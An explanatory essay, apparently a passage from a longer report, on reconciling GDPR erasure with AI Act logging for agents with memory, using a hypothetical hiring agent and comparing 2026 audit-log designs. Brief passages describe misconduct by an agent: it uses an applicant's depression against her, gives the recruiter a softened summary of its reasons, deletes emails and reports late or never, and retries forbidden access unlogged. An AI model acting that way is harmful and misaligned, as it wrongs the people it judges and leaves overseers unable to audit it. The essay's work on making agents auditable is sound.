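Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Under its storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed period, so each company has to choose one and be able to defend it.

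The decay policies that researchers have built into agents work quite differently. MemoryBank strengthens a memory each time the software retrieves it, so a note about a job applicant could last for years because it kept matching new applications. Article 5 lets the company keep the note only while it needs it for the purpose it gave when it collected the data. If that purpose was to fill one vacancy, frequent use after the job was filled would suggest a problem and wouldn't justify keeping the note.

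Article 17 gives people the right to erasure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for a request:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
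- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data from a child who consented to an online service.

A company can refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. The exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims matter most for an agent's records.

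The two regulations defer to each other almost circularly. Article 19 of the AI Act requires six months of logs unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data. An employer could therefore cite the AI Act to keep a log, while an applicant who wants it deleted could cite the Act's exception for data protection law.

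The most sensible reading is that the six-month duty survives an erasure request, while the GDPR limits how much personal data the log contains and how long the company can keep it after the six months. If people could have log entries erased at any time, those the system had treated worst would have the most reason to ask, and the records of their cases would gradually disappear. But the wording doesn't settle the question, and the logging duty won't be in force before December 2027, so courts can't test this reading on it until then.

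Organisations already find the exceptions difficult to apply. In 2025, thirty-two authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB rates overall compliance as "average". Authorities found organisations misusing the exceptions, struggling to set retention periods and to delete data from backups, and relying on ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. Each authority chose which organisations to contact, so the results don't measure how common these problems are across Europe.

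### A rejected applicant asks for erasure

Suppose a hotel group in Valencia starts using a new screening agent in January 2028, after the logging duty begins. On March 3 a woman applies to be a night manager. Her covering letter explains that she was out of work for eight months while being treated for depression. The agent scores her 52 out of 100, below the pass mark of 60, and a recruiter confirms the rejection a week later. On June 3 she asks the company to erase her data. It normally has a month to respond. The six-month minimum retention period for the March 3 log entries ends on September 3.

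Suppose also that she has a year from the rejection to sue for discrimination. Her request affects five records.

| Record | Must stay | Must go | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The company's scoring instructions | Her CV and letter, once no exception applies | A locked copy in case she sues |
| Agent's notes | Nothing about her | Notes about her in the agent's memory | A locked copy, and general lessons drawn from her application |
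| Summary for the recruiter | Nothing in the agent's memory | The copy the agent can retrieve | A locked copy of the score and reasons |
| Event log | The required events, until at least September 3 | Details the log doesn't need | The link between the events and her name |
| Log of the erasure request | Proof of what the company did | Copies of the deleted material | How long to keep her name or email address |

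#### The prompt

The text sent to the model combines the company's scoring instructions with her CV and letter. The company can keep the instructions, because they aren't about her and an auditor would need them to check how the agent judged everyone. It no longer needs her CV to fill the job. Article 17 allows it to keep a copy to defend itself in court, but only if the data is necessary for a claim. Keeping every rejected CV for years in case somebody sued would stretch that exception too far. A locked copy kept until her year to sue runs out is easier to justify, especially if she has complained about the decision.

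The language model's supplier may hold another copy. If the hotel group used OpenAI's API under its standard terms, OpenAI would normally have deleted its log of the prompt after 30 days, well before the request. If the supplier kept nothing, the hotel group's own records would be the only evidence of what the model received.

#### The agent's notes

If the agent wrote "eight-month gap, depression, may recur" in its persistent memory, that note should be deleted first. It records health information, which has special protection under the GDPR, and the agent might use it against her if she applied again. Telling the agent to ignore the note wouldn't be enough, and tests of real assistants have shown that such details easily survive in other copies.

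The note is also the best evidence that the company discriminated against her. If the company erases everything as she asks, she may lose this proof before she knows it exists. She would do better to request a copy of her data first. If she then wants to sue, she can use another GDPR right, restriction of processing, to have the company keep the data for her claim without otherwise using it. To treat her fairly, the company should explain this choice before deleting the note.

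The agent may also have drawn a general lesson, such as "applicants with long gaps tend to score poorly". If nobody can connect that sentence to the applicant, the right to erasure probably doesn't cover it. But if she was the only recent applicant with a long gap, colleagues could easily work out whom it describes, and removing her name wouldn't make it anonymous. The lesson could keep harming other people after all her data was erased. The GDPR's erasure right gives them little help, because they may have no connection to the data the lesson came from.

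#### The summary

The recruiter saw a short summary with the score and two reasons for it, "limited night experience" and "long employment gap". The agent doesn't need to retrieve this summary once the vacancy is filled. The company has a better argument for keeping a locked copy of it than of the full CV, because it is brief and records the reasons a human saw before confirming the rejection. But the summary is weaker evidence than the note, because it replaced "depression" with "long employment gap". A court that saw only the summary might never learn that the agent had treated her illness as a drawback.

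#### The event log

The event log might record that application 4417 arrived at 10:14, that a certain version of the model scored it 52, and that a named recruiter confirmed the rejection on March 10. On the reading suggested above, the company has to keep the events that Article 12 requires until at least September 3, despite the request. It should tell her why it is keeping them.

It is much less clear whether the company has to keep the link between number 4417 and her name. Article 12's purposes mostly concern how the system behaves, and an engineer can discover that a new version rejects twice as many people without knowing who they are. But someone investigating her rejection needs the link. The company could reasonably store the names separately from the log and restrict access to them until the deadline for a claim passes. The log is still personal data as long as the link exists.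 The company could also encrypt the identifying details and later destroy the key, which is called cryptographic erasure.

After September 3, the company can no longer use the legal minimum to justify keeping these entries. The AI Act sets no maximum, so the company could argue that a longer period suits the purpose of a recruitment system. That would be a good argument here because she can sue until March 2029. If the company deleted its logs after six months, she would still have six months to bring a case but much less evidence to support it.

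#### The log of the request

The company has to be able to show that it handled her request properly, and the EDPB recommends procedures for recording such requests. A useful entry would include the date, the systems searched, what the company kept and the exceptions it relied on. For the deletion itself, the company need only write "deleted one note from agent memory". It shouldn't write "deleted note about depression", because that would restore the fact she wanted removed.

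Backups make it harder to remove her name from this log. If the company restores a backup from May, her CV and the agent's note will return, and the company will need a way to recognise them as data it promised to erase. It could keep the application number, or a code computed from her email address, until the last backup containing her data expires. Keeping her full request indefinitely would be hard to justify.

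### How Spain's guidance combines traceability with limited logs

The example would fall under the jurisdiction of Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Its guidance on agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), asks organisations to be able to trace where data came from, who changed it and when, and what it was used for. It recommends logging the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the outside services it uses. It also asks for strict retention periods and for logs that contain only essential information.

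The guidance reconciles these aims partly by separating an agent's working memory, which it uses to do its job, from the logs that people use to supervise it. An agent can therefore lose access to a fact while the organisation keeps the record of what happened. The GDPR still applies to the logs, so organisations have to design both the memory and the logs to let people exercise their rights of access, correction and erasure.

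It also recommends keeping the content of a request in fewer places. One language model may serve a hotel group's recruitment, bookings and complaints, and if it logs every prompt, its log collects personal data from all three. The AEPD suggests a selective "no log" policy for shared components. The model's log would record each request's source and type, but not its text. The recruitment system could keep the text in its own log, with its own access rules and deletion date. In the Valencia example, the company would then have only one log to search for the woman's letter.

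Organisations can also limit what remains by replacing names with codes, setting expiry dates for logs and long-term memory, and dividing the memory by purpose, case or user. With memory divided by purpose, an agent answering a guest's complaint couldn't retrieve a note about a job applicant. The guidance also suggests automatically removing unused or outdated memories. This resembles the researchers' decay policies, but the organisation's deadlines also apply, so even a frequently used memory wouldn't last forever.

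The AEPD is right that logs can both protect people and harm them. A log that can deter a recruiter from looking up an ex-partner's application can also show her manager how long she spent on each candidate and every question she asked the agent. The AEPD warns that this can turn into "hyper-surveillance".

This is the most practical of the official documents, but the organisation still has to make the difficult decision of whether the recruitment log should contain the letter's text, and for how long. A broad reading of the traceability advice would include the sentence about depression, since the agent processed it, but a strict reading of the advice on essential information would leave it out. The guidance doesn't settle this because it is meant to be general and doesn't assess particular uses.

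### Where the UK regulator differs

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its report on agents a month before the Spanish guidance. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, including the right to erasure, but the AI Act isn't part of British law. A London hotel screening applicants for a job in London would therefore normally face the same kind of erasure request without the six-month logging duty, so it would need some other reason to keep the log.

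The ICO's report is also more tentative. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report explicitly isn't guidance or a statement of formal regulatory expectations. Spain recommends specific ways to limit logs, whereas the ICO's *Innovation opportunities* lists as a research topic how much personal data organisations need to store to govern agents. The question is still open, because nobody has shown how much detail a log needs before an outsider can reliably work out why an agent rejected someone.

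The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* puts more emphasis on what an agent can see. Organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. For the Valencia applicant, this could mean removing health information from letters before the agent reads them, which would leave much less to log or erase. But the agent might still guess the reason for an eight-month gap.

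The ICO also doubts that organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and says they may need supervisor agents. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related suggestion, a separate system that reads the logs, interprets them and intervenes if necessary. This could catch problems that no human would have time to find. But the supervisor would need full access to the logs, and if it keeps its own notes, an erasure request has to cover those too.

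The ICO report is better than the Spanish guidance on the effect of errors in memory. It warns that false information in an agent's memory can affect many decisions, and that the remedy may range from resetting some preferences to changing the model. If the agent had wrongly recorded that the applicant was dismissed from her last job, deleting the note would protect her in future. But to find out which earlier decisions the note had affected, the company would need a log of each time the agent used it.

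### When a European regulator orders a company to keep data

General assistants have no standing duty to keep logs under Article 12, but the 2026 amendments let a regulator require companies to retain records in particular cases. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order these developers to retain "all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for checking compliance with the Act.

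The AI Office can fine a company that disobeys. It can also impose periodic penalties on a company that, for example, refuses an inspection or ignores a formal demand for information. The European Parliament and Council capped each day's penalty at 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

This power resembles Judge Wang's preservation order in the New York Times case, but its purpose is narrower. The AI Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a only to enforce the AI Act, so it couldn't gather chats on behalf of newspapers suing over copyright. An order to keep every deleted conversation would also be hard to justify in an investigation into whether users were told that a chatbot was a machine.

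The GDPR's legal-obligation exception to erasure covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. A company could therefore use it to refuse erasure under an order from the AI Office, but not under one from a New York court. To keep a German user's deleted chat under Wang's order, OpenAI would have needed another justification, most plausibly the exception for legal claims. That would have been awkward, since OpenAI was arguing at the time that almost none of the data was relevant to the case. This helps explain why the agreement that ended the order no longer required OpenAI to keep data from European requests.

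### What the exceptions leave unresolved

The logging and erasure rules conflict much less in practice than they appear to. Most general chat is not subject to a logging duty, so erasing it does not breach one. In the Valencia example, the company can record the time, the model version, the score and the recruiter's approval without keeping the applicant's letter. It can remove her from the agent's memory immediately and still keep the required event records until September.

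Logging and erasure conflict over the sentence about depression, because the same words are both private information and evidence. Nian and colleagues' result implies that without them, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the agent used her illness against her. The company could replace the sentence with a label such as "health information present", but a label attached to her application is still health data, and it wouldn't show whether her illness lowered the score. To test that, an investigator would probably want to rerun the application with and without the sentence, which requires the original text.

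For a single applicant, the best solution is to let her choose between immediate erasure and a locked copy kept until her deadline to sue. This works less well if the agent has rejected many people with a history of mental illness. Each of them might reasonably prefer erasure, but together their requests could destroy the evidence of a pattern that none of them could see alone. The company could preserve some of that evidence by counting how the agent treated different groups before deleting the individual records. But it would have to know which groups to count, and it would need to handle health data to count them.

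The company also decides, at least at first, which exception applies, even though it is the likely defendant. It could cite the exception for legal claims to keep a summary that makes the rejection look reasonable, and cite the right to erasure to delete a note that makes the rejection look discriminatory. Each decision might seem lawful by itself. A retention schedule written before anyone applied, with the same period for both records, would make such selective deletion harder, because an authority could compare what the company deleted with what the schedule required.

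## Designs that keep a record while the assistant forgets

A retention schedule can't preserve information that nobody recorded. This is a constant problem with assistants that rewrite their own memory, because the software often logs what the assistant did but overwrites what its memory contained at the time. Three designs published in 2026 separate the memory an assistant uses from the record that other people may need later.

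### What an auditor needs from a log

Nian and colleagues propose ways to measure each of the five parts of an audit verdict, from what the agent did to whether the record is trustworthy. For actions, an auditor would check how many the log includes and how much of each one can be reconstructed. A log that included every database search an agent made but left out the search terms and results would have perfect coverage but be almost useless.

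The researchers define four levels of trustworthiness for the record. At level 0, someone can edit the log without anyone noticing. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so any change breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures also let an outsider check the log without relying on the company that produced it.

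After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of AI developers, government institutes and researchers included auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The group wants developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans. It also wants them to log how retrieved information influenced each decision, which is the most important item for an assistant with a memory.

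Ordinary logs can fall short of what the law requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of people applying for a US credit product and recommended whether to pass, refer or reject them. A US lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. None of the agent frameworks in the paper produced a record of each decision that could meet this duty without extra software.

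The system logged its tool calls, but nothing connected them to an applicant's case, so an auditor who started from a rejection couldn't reliably find the checks that led to it. Guda and colleagues fixed this by making every tool call carry the case number, which meant changing the tools themselves. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. This is one team's account of its own system, but other developers could easily make the same mistake, since logs without case numbers work well for debugging.

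### When the memory has changed since

The same agents also asked some customers for more proof of identity than the rules required, because the store they searched still contained an outdated policy. A log showing that the agent "checked the policy and requested documents" would not reveal the error, because an auditor has to know which version of the policy the agent read. The system now records the document's identifier, the time the agent retrieved it, and a code computed from its text.

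An assistant's notes about a user may change every night and lack the version numbers that banks give their policies, which change less often. Suppose an assistant's memory contains the note "User allows purchases of up to $300", and on Tuesday the assistant buys the user a $240 air purifier. On Wednesday she tells it to ask first in future, and the software rewrites the note as "User wants to approve every purchase". When she disputes the charge a month later, the log shows a purchase without approval and the memory shows a rule against it, so the assistant appears to have disobeyed her.

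Suppose instead that she never allowed any purchases, and the assistant had misread a remark about her budget. On Wednesday she corrects it, and the software makes the same change. The action log and the current memory are the same in both cases, but the assistant had permission in only one. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records "what each step did, but not what it relied on". Tuesday's note and the conversation it came from would settle the dispute in both cases.

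A log of memory changes helps only if it preserves enough of the old text. The deletion log in MaRS, for example, keeps a hash of each deleted memory but not its text.

### Hiding old facts without deleting them

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) presents RD-Forget, a system that keeps the user's original statements in an archive and builds a small temporary memory for each question. In the paper's example, Mira used to work for Acme and now works for Beryl, which is in Lyon.

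A language model reads the archive together with the question and extracts the relevant facts. It gives each fact a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope. Mira's two jobs share a slot, so the software marks Acme as superseded and links it to Beryl. Beryl's location has its own slot and stays active, even if the user mentioned it long before Mira changed jobs. If the user asks which city Mira works in, the assistant gets Beryl and Lyon. If the user asks about her previous job, the software makes Acme available again.

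The assistant then answers from a limited selection of these facts. In principle, the system looks for the set of facts Z that minimises

D(Z), subject to Σ c(m) ≤ 2,048

where D(Z) is the expected loss of accuracy on this question and c(m) is the length of fact m in tokens, plus 8. In practice, a language model ranks the facts and the software adds them in order, skipping any that don't fit.

Li and Li tested this on 78 questions about facts that had changed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, RD-Forget answered 73 correctly (94%). When they left superseded facts visible, it answered 47 correctly (60%). Two existing memory systems, ACE and ReasoningBank, scored 83% and 72%. RD-Forget also beat both with three other models and on two other sets of questions.

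Accuracy on the changed facts fell to 82% when the model that builds the memory did not have the question. A profile like ChatGPT's has this disadvantage because the software writes it before the user asks the question.

The results are good evidence that an assistant can get much of the benefit of forgetting without destroying the original. But they probably overstate how well the system would work in a real product. The same model family built the memory, answered the questions and graded the answers. The test also supplied only the conversations that contained relevant evidence, which is far easier than searching years of chats. Rereading the archive for every question would also take a lot of computation, which the 2,048-token limit doesn't include.

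An archive also doesn't show what the model read before a particular answer. The company could save the temporary memory alongside each answer, so that an auditor could see whether the assistant was relying on Acme or Beryl when it gave its advice. Each saved copy would take up about 8 kilobytes at four characters per token, or roughly 150 megabytes a year for someone who asks 50 questions a day.

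### A log that exposes changes

RD-Forget's archive has no protection against a company that edits it after a dispute begins. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log that exposes such edits. For each action, the log stores what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also identifies the information the agent had retrieved, its code version and any other agent that delegated the task.

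The recorder encrypts these details and stores them separately from a short record. The short record contains a hash of the details, a hash of the previous record, and some readable information, including the time and the name of the tool. About every 100 actions, the software combines the hashes into a single 32-byte code and publishes it on a public blockchain. Anyone with a short record and a few intermediate hashes can check that the record belongs to the published batch.

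The researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Chaining alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Combining the entries into batches exposed that edit too. Publishing the codes also exposed an operator who kept two versions of the log to show to different people.

The recorder added about 48 microseconds per action, and publishing the codes for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network. Most of the tests used simulated agents, but the delay and the fee are so small that even a large error in either wouldn't matter much.

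The design deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, which the Singapore group wants developers to log. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models, that logging it raises privacy problems, and that customers' contracts may forbid it. For disputes about memory, leaving it out is probably a small loss, because the text the model received is better evidence than the model's explanation of how it used that text.

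More seriously, the recorder can't capture an action that bypasses it. It may also miss the text of a memory. If the agent searches its memory with a tool, the recorder stores the result. If other software inserts the memory into the context window automatically, the recorder may have only a hash of it. The company would then also need an archive of old versions of the memory.

### Erasing the middle entry

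Suppose the log contains three entries about the air purifier. Real hashes are very long numbers, so this example uses two-digit ones. Each chain code is the previous chain code multiplied by 3, plus the hash of the new text, with only the last two digits kept.

| Entry | Readable information | Encrypted text | Hash of text | Chain code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, approval | The user allows purchases of up to $300 | 41 | 3 × 0 + 41 = 41 |
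| 2 | 09:02, memory search | The search finds "User has asthma" | 86 | 3 × 41 + 86 = 209, so 09 |
| 3 | 09:03, purchase | The assistant buys an air purifier for $240 | 23 | 3 × 9 + 23 = 50 |

The operator publishes the final code, 50. When the user later asks the company to erase her diagnosis, it destroys every key that could decrypt entry 2. The text is now unreadable, but its hash, 86, stays in the record. An auditor can still repeat the calculation, get 41, 09 and 50, and confirm that the log is intact.

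If the company had instead removed the whole entry, the last code would have been 3 × 41 + 23 = 146, or 46, which doesn't match the published 50. If it had replaced the text with something whose hash was 87, the last code would have been 53. The auditor can therefore tell an unreadable entry from a missing or altered one.

Destroying the right keys is harder than it sounds. The software computes them in two steps:

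batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so if the company deletes only the key to entry 2, it can recompute that key from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. The formulas imply that the master secret poses the same problem, since anyone who has it can recompute the batch key.

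To erase only entry 2, the company would have to save separate keys for entries 1 and 3, do the same for its other batches, and then destroy the batch key and the master secret. Giving every entry its own random key from the start would be simpler. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 entries would take up only 3.2 megabytes, and the company could delete any one of them without affecting the rest.

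After the erasure, an auditor can still confirm that the purchase was within the $300 limit. But if a rule forbids the assistant from using health information to choose products, the auditor can no longer tell whether it complied. The auditor can see in the log that the assistant searched its memory a minute before the purchase, but can no longer see what the search found.

The diagnosis may not be completely gone either. Entry 3 might include the search phrase "air purifier for asthma", so the company would have to check the other entries for copies. Someone could also guess the erased text, compute its hash and see whether it matches. Guessing is harder when an entry contains many details, and adding random data to the entry before hashing it would prevent this.

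### Giving the user the record

Under both of these designs, a company would normally hold the record. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware. People already have a right to see the data a company holds about them, and Zhang would extend that right to what an agent did on their behalf.

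Zhang's program, PunkGo, runs on the user's computer and is the only software allowed to write to the log. Agents submit their actions to it, and it checks their permissions before adding an entry. The user can export any part of the log with a proof that the entries are unchanged. In one test, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof failed as intended. The program handles about 400 actions a second, which is more than enough for one person.

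Users can also mark certain actions as needing approval, and the log keeps both the agent's request and the user's answer. This resembles constraint pinning, except that the rule is outside the text the model reads, so compaction can't remove it. But PunkGo doesn't carry out actions itself. An agent with direct access to an inbox could delete emails and report it later, or never. The user would need other software to block that access.

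The record is also less complete than the principle requires. PunkGo logs what agents claim they did, without checking the result. It doesn't log actions that it rejects, so an agent could try 50 times to open a forbidden folder without leaving an entry. An investigator might want to see those attempts. Zhang says logging them could be an optional extension, but it should probably be the default.

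### A user, an auditor, a court and a thief

| | RD-Forget | Agent Flight Recorder | Right to History |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who wants erasure | The fact leaves current answers but stays in the archive | The text becomes unreadable if the operator destroys every relevant key and copy | She can wipe the whole log, but can't yet erase single entries securely |
| Auditor | Can read the original statements, but not what the model used unless the company saved it | Can verify the log and read the entries that the operator unlocks | Can verify whatever the user chooses to export |
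| Court | Can order the company to produce the archive | Can order the operator to produce any keys that still exist | Has to get the log from the user, who may have destroyed it |
| Thief | Can read the archive, unless the company encrypts it separately | Gets the readable information, and the text too if the keys are also stolen | Can read or rewrite the log with full control of the computer |

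RD-Forget is least useful to a user who wants information erased. If she asks the assistant to forget that she worked for Acme, hiding the fact may satisfy her until someone asks about her job history. The archive also remains available to courts and thieves. Li and Li designed the system for accuracy, so these limits don't defeat its purpose, but a company shouldn't describe RD-Forget to users as deletion.

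Agent Flight Recorder offers a better compromise, provided the operator is honest about the keys. An auditor investigating three actions can receive three entry keys, which unlock only those actions. But a court that obtains the key to a batch of 100 actions can read all 100, even if it needs far fewer. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their protection works when the operator cooperates with an audit, but not when someone compels it to hand over the batch key. A judge who understood the system could order the operator to hand over only the entry keys.

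Destroying keys doesn't get around a preservation order either. If OpenAI had encrypted its deleted chats and then destroyed the keys in June 2025, the publishers would have lost the evidence just as if it had deleted the text. Before a dispute arises, the operator has to decide how long to keep the keys, for example until the end of a legally required logging period.

Destroying the keys also might not satisfy the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and how easily someone could link the remaining information to a person. In the air purifier example, the readable information shows only a memory search and a purchase. If the tool had been called "medical records search" and the log belonged to one user's account, an outsider could learn something about her health without decrypting anything.

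Zhang points out that the GDPR generally doesn't apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes. This exemption covers someone whose agent books her holidays, but not a company that installs PunkGo on its employees' computers. For organisations, Zhang proposes encrypting entries and destroying the keys, but hasn't built this yet. The proposed version would compute its hashes from the encrypted text, so an outsider couldn't test guesses about an erased entry without the key.

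Giving users the record protects them from a company that edits, loses or sells it. The order against OpenAI also could not have directly reached chats stored only on users' own computers. But most assistants send users' prompts to a company's servers, where another copy may exist. Giving users the record also does very little for people whom the user harms. If the only record of the Tumbler Ridge conversations had been on the attacker's computer, she could have destroyed it before the attack.

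A user can falsify her own log too. PunkGo protects against agents that try to change the record, but not against someone with full control of the machine, who could stop the program and rebuild the log. A bank disputing a payment would have good reason to distrust a log that only its customer has held. Publishing the log's codes regularly, as Agent Flight Recorder does, would reduce this problem, because the customer couldn't change entries made before the last publication without someone noticing.

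### How rare these records are

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, examined 435 works and recorded which stages of the memory lifecycle each one covered. Retrieval appeared in 269 of them, auditing in 88, and forgetting in 66. Only 27 included any way to roll back a bad memory or its effects. The survey describes auditing as sparse and "shallow where it exists".

These numbers describe a selection of mostly academic work, so they don't show how many commercial products keep good records. The survey also looked at public documentation for several deployed assistants and found that the documentation rarely lets users see which sources a derived memory came from.

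According to the survey, the audits are weak because systems don't record provenance when they write a memory. An auditor can inspect what the memory contains now, but can only guess which earlier memory led to an action. Provenance appeared in 153 works, but mostly as fixed logs that don't track how one memory produced another. Some designs do keep a permanent history, but a log that forbids any change can't honour an erasure request. Agent Flight Recorder partly avoids this by making the hashes permanent and the text erasable.

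Nobody can add these links properly after a dispute begins. Nian and colleagues tested a method for working out which of several agents wrote each part of a text when the logs are missing. Even this method relies on hidden signals that the software must add as the agents write, and it can't show whether anyone followed the rules.

The technical burden is a weak excuse for not keeping better records. In another of Nian and colleagues' tests, software that checked each action before it ran and kept a signed, chained log added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, too short for a user to notice. Legal risk is probably a bigger deterrent. The credit system that Guda and colleagues describe needed its case records because lending law requires specific reasons for a rejection. A company without such a duty would be paying to create evidence that its customers could use against it.
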